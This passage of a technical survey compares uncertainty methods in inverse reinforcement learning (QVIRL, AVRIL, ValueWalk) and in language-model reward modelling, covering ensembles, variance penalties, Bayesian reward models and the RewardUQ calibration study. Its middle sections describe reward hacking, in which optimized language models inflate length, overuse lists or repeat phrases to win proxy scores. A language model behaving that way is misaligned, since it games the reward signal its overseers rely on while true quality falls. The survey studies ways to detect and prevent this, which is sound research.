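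*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which replaces the single set of action values with a distribution. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the value of each action in each state, along with a short list of numbers that determines how strongly any two values are correlated. QVIRL then derives the distribution of rewards from the distribution of action values. If an action always leads to the same next state, and V′ is the value of the best action there, then

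Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ · Cov(Q, V′) + γ² · Var(V′)

With a single set of action values, every term on the right is zero, so AVRIL needs a separate network for the spread.

Correlations between the values strongly affect the uncertainty in the reward. Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state changes none of the expert's choices there, so the learner can be very unsure of the values while knowing how they compare. Suppose Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 5 and γ is 0.9. If their correlation is 0.95, the reward has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Ignoring the correlation would give 6.7.

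QVIRL relies on two main approximations. The maximum of several normally distributed values is not normally distributed, so QVIRL takes the actions one at a time and replaces each running maximum with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. It also uses an approximate formula for the average of the Boltzmann probabilities over uncertain action values. Both approximations could distort the posterior, so the researchers compared QVIRL with ValueWalk.

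### Coverage on 100 random grids

Each of the 100 grids had 64 states, with random rewards and some terminal states. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so the learner saw the expert act in at most 25 states. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from each posterior as the reference. The researchers chose the λ for AVRIL that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids, which favored AVRIL because a user without a reference posterior could not tune λ this way.

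| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Average log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −7.57 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, about five times as often as they should have. An overseer who relied on them would have been badly misled, even though the model of the human was correct. QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as those from sampling.

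A method can have good coverage without having learned much. The researchers drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution the learners used as a prior, so ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior would also have given coverage of about 90%. The average log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. Twenty-five steps evidently reveal little about the reward in any one state.

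They give much more information about what to do. The next table scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true rewards scores 100. Each learner planned once for the posterior mean and once for CVaR over the worst 10% of cases. The last two columns show how every policy scores under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Policy | Return under the true rewards | Expected return under the reference posterior | CVaR under the reference posterior |
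|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true rewards | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Planning for CVaR raised QVIRL's CVaR by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered its expected return by about 17 points. For ValueWalk, CVaR rose by 2.2 points and expected return fell by 4.4. The researchers suggest that QVIRL's approximation is less accurate for the worst cases than for the average, which would explain why it lost so much return for so little gain in CVaR. They also write that planning for CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but in their results AVRIL, whose ordinary policy did worse than random, improved on every measure, including mean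 return.

CVaR probably added little to planning for the mean. The prior gave every state an average reward of −1, so unfamiliar states already looked slightly unattractive. By contrast, the best policy for the true rewards crossed states that the learner knew little about, and its CVaR was close to a random policy's.

Caution makes a bigger difference when a single state with an unknown reward lies on the way to the goal. In another of the paper's examples, the learner knows the reward of every square but one. Crossing that square is worth 8.0 on average, compared with 5.2 for going around it. If the learner subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, crossing is worth only 2.7, so the learner goes around.

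The table also shows that returns forecast from a posterior can be too high. ValueWalk's mean policy had an expected return of 112 under ValueWalk's own posterior but earned 75. With the right prior and human model, the two figures should agree on average, apart from distortions caused by the 0-to-100 scale. The way the grids were built may explain part of the gap. The tenth of states with the highest rewards ended the episode, so an agent could collect those rewards only once. The prior treated all states alike, so it overestimated the rewards in states where an agent could stay and keep collecting. Coverage averaged over all states can still look fine, because the prior is too high for some states and too low for others.

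### What happens when β is wrong

All three methods used the β that had generated the demonstrations. In a separate test, the researchers simulated experts at four levels of β, from nearly random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on each expert using each of the four values in turn. They measured how much less probability QVIRL gave to the best action than the expert did.

With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a lower β, meaning a less reliable expert, than the true one. With up to 15 demonstrations, matching the true β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. This is probably because a low β works like the tempering described in the previous section, which helps most when evidence is scarce.

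Two earlier studies had similar results. In simulations with Boltzmann-rational feedback, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that underestimating β led to about as little regret as knowing it or fitting it to data. The learned rewards were less accurate, but mostly in ways that did not affect behaviour. Jeon and colleagues studied a related parameter for how deliberately a person chooses what kind of feedback to give. A robot that assumed this choice was deliberate when it was not had high regret, but assuming the true value did not always give the lowest regret.

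So designers who have to guess β should guess low, especially for a system that asks questions or plans cautiously. A low guess does slow learning, as tempering does. Measuring β would be better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β can improve reward learning but requires a calibration task in which the reward function is already known.

### Larger tasks, where no reference exists

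The researchers also trained QVIRL on two Atari games, using only screen pixels and 20 demonstrations from a trained expert program. They compared it with other methods, including IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of action values and so produces a point estimate. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the expert's next action. The table gives each method's game score and the average log probability it assigned to the expert's actions in demonstrations not used for training.

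| Method | Pong score | Pong log probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

IQ-Learn and QVIRL played about equally well, with differences in score within the margin of error. Playing well only requires ranking the best action highest, which can be done with a point estimate. But their predictions of the expert's actions were very different. In Pong, QVIRL's average corresponds to a probability of about 12% for the expert's action, and IQ-Learn's to about 0.0004%. IQ-Learn must often have given the expert's action a probability close to zero.

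Part of this gap comes from the scoring. QVIRL averaged its predictions over its uncertainty, which makes them less extreme, while the other methods used their action values directly. Averaging is a benefit of having a posterior, but IQ-Learn might have closed some of the gap with a lower β, and the researchers did not report testing this. Both games normally offer six actions, so a uniform guess would score −1.79 per action. If the table's figures are averages per action, as they appear to be, a uniform guess would beat every method in both games, including QVIRL.

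A posterior should also help a system choose which demonstrations to request. On the random grids, each learner could request up to 30 short demonstrations from the expert, starting each one in the state it expected to be most informative about the rewards. QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten requests, which would be expected if its uncertainty estimates hardly change with new evidence. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already rejected AVRIL for this purpose because its uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

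In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the previous section, QVIRL started with one demonstration and chose further starting points from 100 candidates. It learned much faster when it chose them to gain information about the rewards, or to reduce the risk of high regret, than when it chose at random. The test compared these methods only with random choice, so it does not show whether a measure of uncertainty that needs less computation, such as disagreement in an ensemble, would have done as well.

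Nobody has checked the coverage of QVIRL's reward intervals on tasks as large as the Atari games, because ValueWalk is too slow to supply a reference posterior for them. There are reasons to expect the intervals to be less reliable there than on the grids. In continuous tasks, someone has to choose how heavily QVIRL weights distance from the prior, whereas on the grids Bayes' rule fixes that weight. The Atari prior also depends on hand-picked settings for how similar two screens are. QVIRL learns its uncertainty only in the states it trains on, so it needs extra data from states the expert did not visit, which is where an overseer would most want an uncertainty estimate. Every expert in these tests was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, so the results don't show how reliable the intervals would be with human demonstrators.

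## Reward-model ensembles and penalties for uncertainty in language-model training

The experiments in the previous section measured how often a learner's intervals contained the truth, averaged over a whole map. Rare errors in a learned reward function matter more in language-model training, because developers search a huge range of responses for the ones that score highest. An error that inflates the score of one response in ten thousand would barely change average coverage, but a search through ten thousand responses has a good chance of picking that response.

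In reward hacking, or overoptimization, the reward model's scores keep rising after the responses have started to get worse. An ordinary reward model is a point estimate. Researchers have tried to prevent overoptimization by adding a measure of uncertainty and lowering the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain.

### How optimization finds a reward model's errors

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise

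E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is its starting version. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and the KL weight τ is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence. Best-of-n sampling also diverges from the starting model, but slowly as n grows. Picking the best of 12,500 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8.4.

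Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem without paying people to judge every response. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, its gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants:

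best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches four times its level at the gold score's peak. Under the second, it does so at about 7.4 times that level. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

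Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the effect of data size. In the 2022 study, a KL penalty only acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

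Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward only 2 points above average, because half of its advantage is expected to be noise. For a response that scores 6 points above average, the expected true reward is 3 points above average. Noise of this kind would make the true reward rise more slowly than the score but never fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the gap must also have another cause.

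A likely cause is that the errors grow as responses become less like the training data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an extreme case. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an overtrained model repeated phrases about ensuring integrity and quality until it ran out of space. The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

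A correct posterior would prevent the fall without extra caution. Its mean would be 2 for the response that scores 4, and it would be low for repetitive text if such text is usually bad. The planning result in the first section implies that choosing the response with the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected reward, however many responses there are. Overoptimization therefore shows that the reward model's central estimate is too high for the responses the search finds. A measure of uncertainty improves the average result only if it helps identify those responses.

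### Five reward models in place of one

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five. All five members learned from the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. The researchers combined the scores in three ways:

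- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance penalty takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance among the members, where λ is a setting that the developer chooses.

Their setup followed the 2022 study. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. In some experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels to mimic how often human raters disagree.

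In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for single reward models. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. The mean rule led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one member with a very high score can raise the average.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably affect the final score. A single reward model required a KL weight of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score.

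The disagreement among the members shows why the penalty worked. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the model towards responses that the members scored differently. Adding members beyond the fourth brought little improvement.

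### Mistakes that every member shares

These experiments treated the gold model's judgements as correct by definition and trained the proxies on them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also asked whether five copies of one pretrained network, fine-tuned with different seeds, differ enough to be useful.

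One study pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were all about 71% accurate, differing by less than a percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The comparisons used for training had not determined how to score the kinds of response that optimization selects.

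The baseline of a reward function is arbitrary, so each member of an ensemble can add a different constant to its scores for a prompt. The lowest score may then come from the member with the lowest baseline, regardless of the quality of the response, so the minimum and the median mean little without some correction. To make the scores comparable before combining them, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

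The next table gives the win rate for best-of-n summaries, which is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Different pretraining runs thus gave more than twice the improvement of different fine-tuning runs, though pretraining five networks takes far more computation. The rule for combining rewards mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This may be partly because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues searched through 12,500, which gives a single faulty ensemble member many more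 chances to determine which response is chosen.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble and may have shared its errors, so the researchers also asked a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the responses. Its judgements revealed more reward hacking. Among models trained with different KL weights, those that had moved further from the starting version tended to have lower win rates. The researchers then looked for changes in style:

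- About 8% of the responses in the comparison data for a helpful assistant contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the assistant's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them less to get wrong.

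Training against the ensemble and training against its individual members both produced these changes. If all ten members of an ensemble give a list a score of 3, the mean and minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero, so no rule for combining the scores can lower the result. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between two answers, but to underestimate it for unfamiliar cases.

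### Uncertainty from less computation

Training and running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ways to use less. One approach gives a single network several final layers and treats each as an ensemble member. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a network with three final layers reached about the same gold score as three full reward models. Another approach, LoRA, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of final layers. The pretraining results are a reason for caution about both approaches, because members that share most of a network probably make most of the same mistakes.

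Yang and colleagues built a Bayesian reward model that needs only one trained network. They fine-tuned it with LoRA and then applied a Laplace approximation to the weights LoRA added. For each response, this gives a normal distribution centred on the ordinary score, with a variance that should be larger for responses unlike the training data. They subtracted a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the score.

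They tested the method in much the same setup as Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score of the ordinary model, a MAP estimate, began to fall when the number of responses was large. Either penalty gave considerably better results. Ensembles also did much better than the single model, and an ensemble of Bayesian reward models did better still.

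The combined method penalises each ensemble member's own estimate of its uncertainty but leaves out the disagreement between members, which is what made ensembles useful in the first place. Its formula treats the members as independent measurements and computes the variance of their average. Suppose each of five members has an estimated variance of 1, and four score a response at 3 while the fifth scores it at −1. The formula gives a variance of 0.2, the same as if all five had agreed. If each member is instead an equally probable candidate for the true reward function, the total variance is 3.56, with 1 from within the members and 2.56 from their disagreement.

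### One formula for the different rules

Researchers had proposed these rules mainly because they worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them from a single formula. If the reward is known, the model that maximises the training objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

With τ = 1, one more unit of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. Hahami and colleagues asked what single number should replace r when the system has only a probability distribution p over the reward. They derived this number, which they call the effective reward, in two ways.

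The first derivation treats training as a problem of inference. It imagines an event, "this response is optimal", that has probability exp(r/τ) once the rewards have been shifted so that the highest is zero. When r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/τ) over p. Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, then gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · E[exp(r/τ)]. A known reward would give the same probabilities if it were equal to

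optimistic reward = τ · log E[exp(r/τ)]

The exponential function gets steeper as r increases, so high values of r affect the average more than low ones, and the optimistic reward is never below the mean. If two responses have the same mean and bell-shaped uncertainty, the language model will favour the more uncertain one, whereas a defence against reward hacking should make it favour the more certain one.

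This increase appears because the derivation averages exp(r/τ) instead of r, which follows from the assumed link between reward and the imaginary event. Bayesian reasoning does not require the increase. The KL term in the training objective doesn't depend on the reward, so averaging the whole objective over p replaces r with its mean.

The second derivation assumes an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary pays τ for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p, and so minimises

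E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q, p)

The solution multiplies the probability of each possible reward by exp(−r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability towards the low rewards. The minimum is

pessimistic reward = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

and it is never above the mean. When τ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, changes become free and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a bell curve, the result is exactly

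mean − variance / (2τ)

This is the variance penalty, with λ equal to 1/(2τ).

If eight of ten ensemble members score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| τ | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward | Variance formula | Adversary's probability for a score of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.78 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 93% |
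| 0.25 | 2.94 | −0.60 | −2.92 | Over 99.9% |

At τ = 10, the variance formula is almost exact. At τ = 1, its result is too high, because the variance does not show that the disagreement comes from two very low scores. At τ = 0.25, it gives −2.92, far below any member's score, and it falls below the lowest score whenever τ is less than 0.4. A language model trained with it at τ = 0.25 would favour a response that all ten members score at −2 over this one, even though every member scores this one higher. The variance rule that Liampas used for cautious robots can cause the same error. The exact pessimistic reward cannot, because it always lies between the lowest score and the mean.

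Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. This argument is reasonable when τ is large, but the exact formula seems safer when τ is small and a minority of members give very low scores, as they might for a response that exploits the other members.

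Hahami and colleagues also present λ = 1/(2τ) as a principled value that removes the need to tune λ. In practice this can make the penalty extremely strong. Coste and colleagues combined their ensembles with a KL weight of 0.01, and using that weight as τ would make λ equal to 50. In their experiments, λ = 0.5 worked best in best-of-n sampling, and λ = 0.1 was enough to keep the disagreement from growing much in reinforcement learning. With τ = 0.01, the exact formula gives −0.98 for the example, which is practically the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's τ need not equal the one that holds the language model near its starting version. But if the two can differ, the developer again has to choose a value for the adversary's τ.

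The adversary can also pick a new distribution for each response, so the low scores for two responses may come from different ensemble members. As with the robots that planned for the worst case at each step, this is more cautious than assuming a single unknown reward function applies throughout. Hahami and colleagues did not train a language model with their formula, so its advantage over the simpler rules remains theoretical.

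### Whether a penalty needs a posterior

The derivation starts from a posterior over rewards, but the experiments got good results with five networks that differ only in their random seeds, which are at best a rough approximation to a posterior. If a method's variances are all four times too large, a developer can divide λ by four and get the same choices. A tuned penalty needs only the variance to be higher for responses whose scores are too high. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. When λ is fixed at 1/(2τ), the developer cannot rescale the variances this way, so they have to be right. The next section examines how often they are.

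Tuning requires a trustworthy measure of quality. The gold model provided one in these experiments, but outside them a developer would need new human judgements of the optimised responses.

The KL penalty is an even simpler warning signal because it contains no information about the reward and treats every departure from the starting model as equally risky. Disagreement among reward models is more specific, which is probably why the ensembles worked with a twentieth of the KL weight.

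*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement as an explicit warning signal. The method reduces the influence of a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when human annotators disagree about its reward. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. However, the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators, so the figure is weak evidence about language models.

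Singha's method assumes that the average size of the reward error is bounded by a quantity that rises with the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption could fail in cases like the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where the reward models agreed but were wrong. The second kind of disagreement also measures aleatoric uncertainty. People may disagree about an action even when its average value to them is well known. Lowering its reward then doesn't protect against error and only makes the system avoid controversial actions, which a developer may or may not want.

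A good posterior should stay wide on whether people want lists in half of all answers. The data show little about this, since lists were equally common among the responses people preferred and those they rejected. The trained ensemble's predictions did not stay wide, because none of its members scored lists low. Inverse reward design has the same difficulty when every candidate reward function gives lava the same reward. Yang and colleagues' method could give a warning if its variance grows for answers full of lists, but they measured success by the gold score, which does not show whether the method would catch such habits.

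A prior can also correct the central estimate directly, which makes a penalty less necessary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from many factors by multiplying each factor's strength in a response by a weight shared across all responses, then adding the results. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the prior favours rewards that depend on only a few factors. This should drive the weights of misleading factors towards zero.

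With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter network, the method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. It also reduced the bias toward longer responses, one of the biases that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared. On a test in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. In best-of-n sampling, the method's score kept tracking a gold reward model's score after an ordinary reward model's had begun to diverge from it.

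The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses. They preferred the trained model in 51% of their judgements and its starting version in 31%, and judged the rest ties. The comparison does not show whether training against an ordinary reward model would have done as well. Duan and colleagues also report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight standard tests for two language models, but their averages for the starting models do not match the individual scores they list. The gains calculated from those scores are 7.5 and 0.2 points, and nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two tests, one of reading comprehension and one of trivia.

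These results support using the prior more than keeping the posterior. The reward contains no penalty for uncertainty, and Duan and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to having few active factors. They also got the best results when they gave the prior a weight of 0.00001 in training, whereas the standard variational approximation to a posterior uses 1. The widths of the resulting distributions are therefore unlikely to measure uncertainty reliably, even though the reward has improved.

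A posterior has a clear advantage over a warning signal in that it can be updated with Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses such updates to adapt a reward model to a few examples of what someone wants.

The most direct remedy for mistakes that all ensemble members share is to ask people to compare the optimised responses, such as an answer full of lists with a plain one. Coste and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training began and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on fresh judgements.

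## RewardUQ: how calibration depends on method, prior and starting model

A fixed penalty for uncertainty, or an interval that an overseer reads, works as intended only if the uncertainty estimate is about the right size. *RewardUQ*, by Yang, Stante and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), compares four common ways of computing such estimates for reward models. It studies the estimates themselves, not what happens when a language model trains against them.

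All four methods start from a language model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then compute a reward r and an uncertainty u, and report the interval r ± k·u, where the researcher chooses the width multiplier k.

- The ensemble of small output networks leaves the language model unchanged and trains 20 small networks on its embeddings. The mean of their scores is r and the standard deviation is u.
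- The ensemble of adapters trains eight LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer, so the members can differ in their embeddings as well as in how they score them.
- Dropout sampling uses a language model trained directly on comparisons. The reward of a response depends on how much more probable training has made it. The method switches off a few randomly chosen numbers in the embedding, recomputes the reward, and repeats this 20 times to get a mean and a standard deviation.
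- The Bayesian linear layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and keeps a posterior over the weights.

### The posterior of the linear layer

The reward is r = θ · z, where z is the embedding and θ is the vector of weights. The prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The prior's precision is λ, so a larger λ means a narrower prior.

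Suppose people preferred a response with embedding z⁺ to one with embedding z⁻, and let Δ = z⁺ − z⁻. With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives this choice the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · Δ)). By Bayes' rule,

−log P(θ | D) = −Σ log p + (λ/2) · |θ|² + constant

where the sum runs over the comparisons. The MAP estimate is the θ that makes this smallest. Close to its lowest point, the function is nearly a parabola, and a bell curve is exactly the distribution whose negative logarithm is a parabola. The Laplace approximation therefore replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the MAP estimate. Its width comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function curves:

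H = Σ p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ + λI

The inverse of H gives the variances and covariances of the weights, so the standard deviation of the reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

For example, suppose the two responses differed by one unit on one feature in 1,000 comparisons, and the model gave each of those choices a probability p near 0.5. Suppose also that the responses never differed on a second feature.

| Prior precision λ | Standard deviation of the tested weight | Standard deviation of the untested weight |
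|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 31.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.32 |

The prior hardly matters where there is plenty of evidence, but it completely determines the uncertainty where there is none, as it did for the lava weight in inverse reward design. Held-out comparisons cannot show which λ is right if they never vary the untested feature. In the ETH researchers' search, the best λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, the full range they tried, depending on the starting model.

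The formulas in *RewardUQ* differ from this derivation in two ways. First, *RewardUQ* omits the factor p(1 − p) so that H can be updated with less computation when new comparisons arrive. The factor is at most 1/4, so omitting it gives each comparison at least four times the weight it should have. As a result, the standard deviation is at most half what it should be wherever the evidence outweighs the prior. In the example, it falls from 0.063 to 0.032.

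The other difference is that the formula for the MAP estimate averages over the comparisons, while the formula for H adds them up. Averaging over n comparisons gives the same estimate as adding them up and multiplying λ by n. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the MAP estimate corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the width of the intervals corresponds to one with a standard deviation of 10. If the software follows the printed formulas, the centre and width of each interval are therefore based on different priors.

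### Testing intervals when nobody knows the true reward

With only recorded choices to test against, the ETH researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Their ranking score is

score = C / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a)

where a is the share of comparisons the model gets right, C is the share it gets right confidently, and W is the share it gets wrong confidently. A model with a = 80%, C = 50% and W = 4% scores 0.48. With zero-width intervals, the same model would be confident every time and would score 0.40.

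A point estimate could also score well if the developer gave every response an interval of the same width. A prediction would then count as confident whenever the two rewards were far enough apart. The study did not test this baseline, so it does not show how much is gained by letting the uncertainty vary between responses.

Two further measures assess calibration. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often people made the predicted choice. The interval version uses the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's to compute an upper bound on the probability that people prefer the first response. It counts an error only when people prefer that response more often than that bound. Extremely wide intervals would have zero error, so a low error is evidence that the intervals are not too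 narrow, but not that they are the right width.

Combining opposite ends of the intervals also ignores the correlation between the rewards. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32. With k = 2, the margin for the difference should be about 0.63 in either direction, but the test uses 4. This matters for the linear layer because both responses can share a large uncertainty about the reward's arbitrary baseline, which cancels when their rewards are compared.

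This may be why the researchers used k = 0.5 for the linear layer but k = 2 for dropout sampling and the ensemble of small networks. If the posterior were an exact bell curve, the interval would contain the true reward 38% of the time with k = 0.5 and 95% of the time with k = 2. The accompanying software, lasgroup's *RewardUQ*, returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. An overseer who sees only these three numbers cannot tell how much confidence the bounds represent.

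### No method won throughout

The researchers trained on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They chose the settings on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and tested the results on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The starting models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The ensemble of adapters and dropout sampling take more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

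The Bayesian linear layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. With general models, the two methods that leave the language model unchanged did worse than the two that fine-tune it, but they improved a great deal when they started from an existing reward model.

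The starting model matters so much because its embedding is, in effect, part of the prior. A linear layer can learn only rewards that are weighted sums of the embedding's components. If a polite answer and a flattering one have nearly the same embedding, they will get nearly the same reward and interval, even if people feel very differently about them. The posterior treats the embedding as certain, so u doesn't reflect this limitation.

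Calibration was reasonable in most cases, with expected calibration error typically below 0.10 and the interval version below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small networks on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where interval error rose sharply.

Gains in ranking score shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. Its other results give little support to that explanation. In the calibration plots, which compare models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, it is the smaller models that are slightly overconfident when they make a firm prediction. The appendix reports that confident errors become less common as models grow, though this decrease is slower than the increase in confident correct predictions. The key findings on the project page describe calibration as generally well-behaved and do not mention overconfidence in larger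 models.

The diminishing returns from larger models may also partly reflect how the ranking score weighs errors. Suppose a larger model halves the error rate from 30% to 15%, while confident errors fall from 6% to 4.5% of all comparisons. Confident errors then make up 30% of errors instead of 20%, so the score's penalty rises slightly, from 0.136 to 0.141, even though confident errors are rarer. Larger models also have less room to improve. The rise in interval error at 32 billion parameters is better evidence of overconfidence, but it concerns one method and one starting model.

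### What each setting does at its extremes

Several settings change the reported uncertainty without any change in the evidence.

| Setting | At or near zero | Very large |
|---|---|---|
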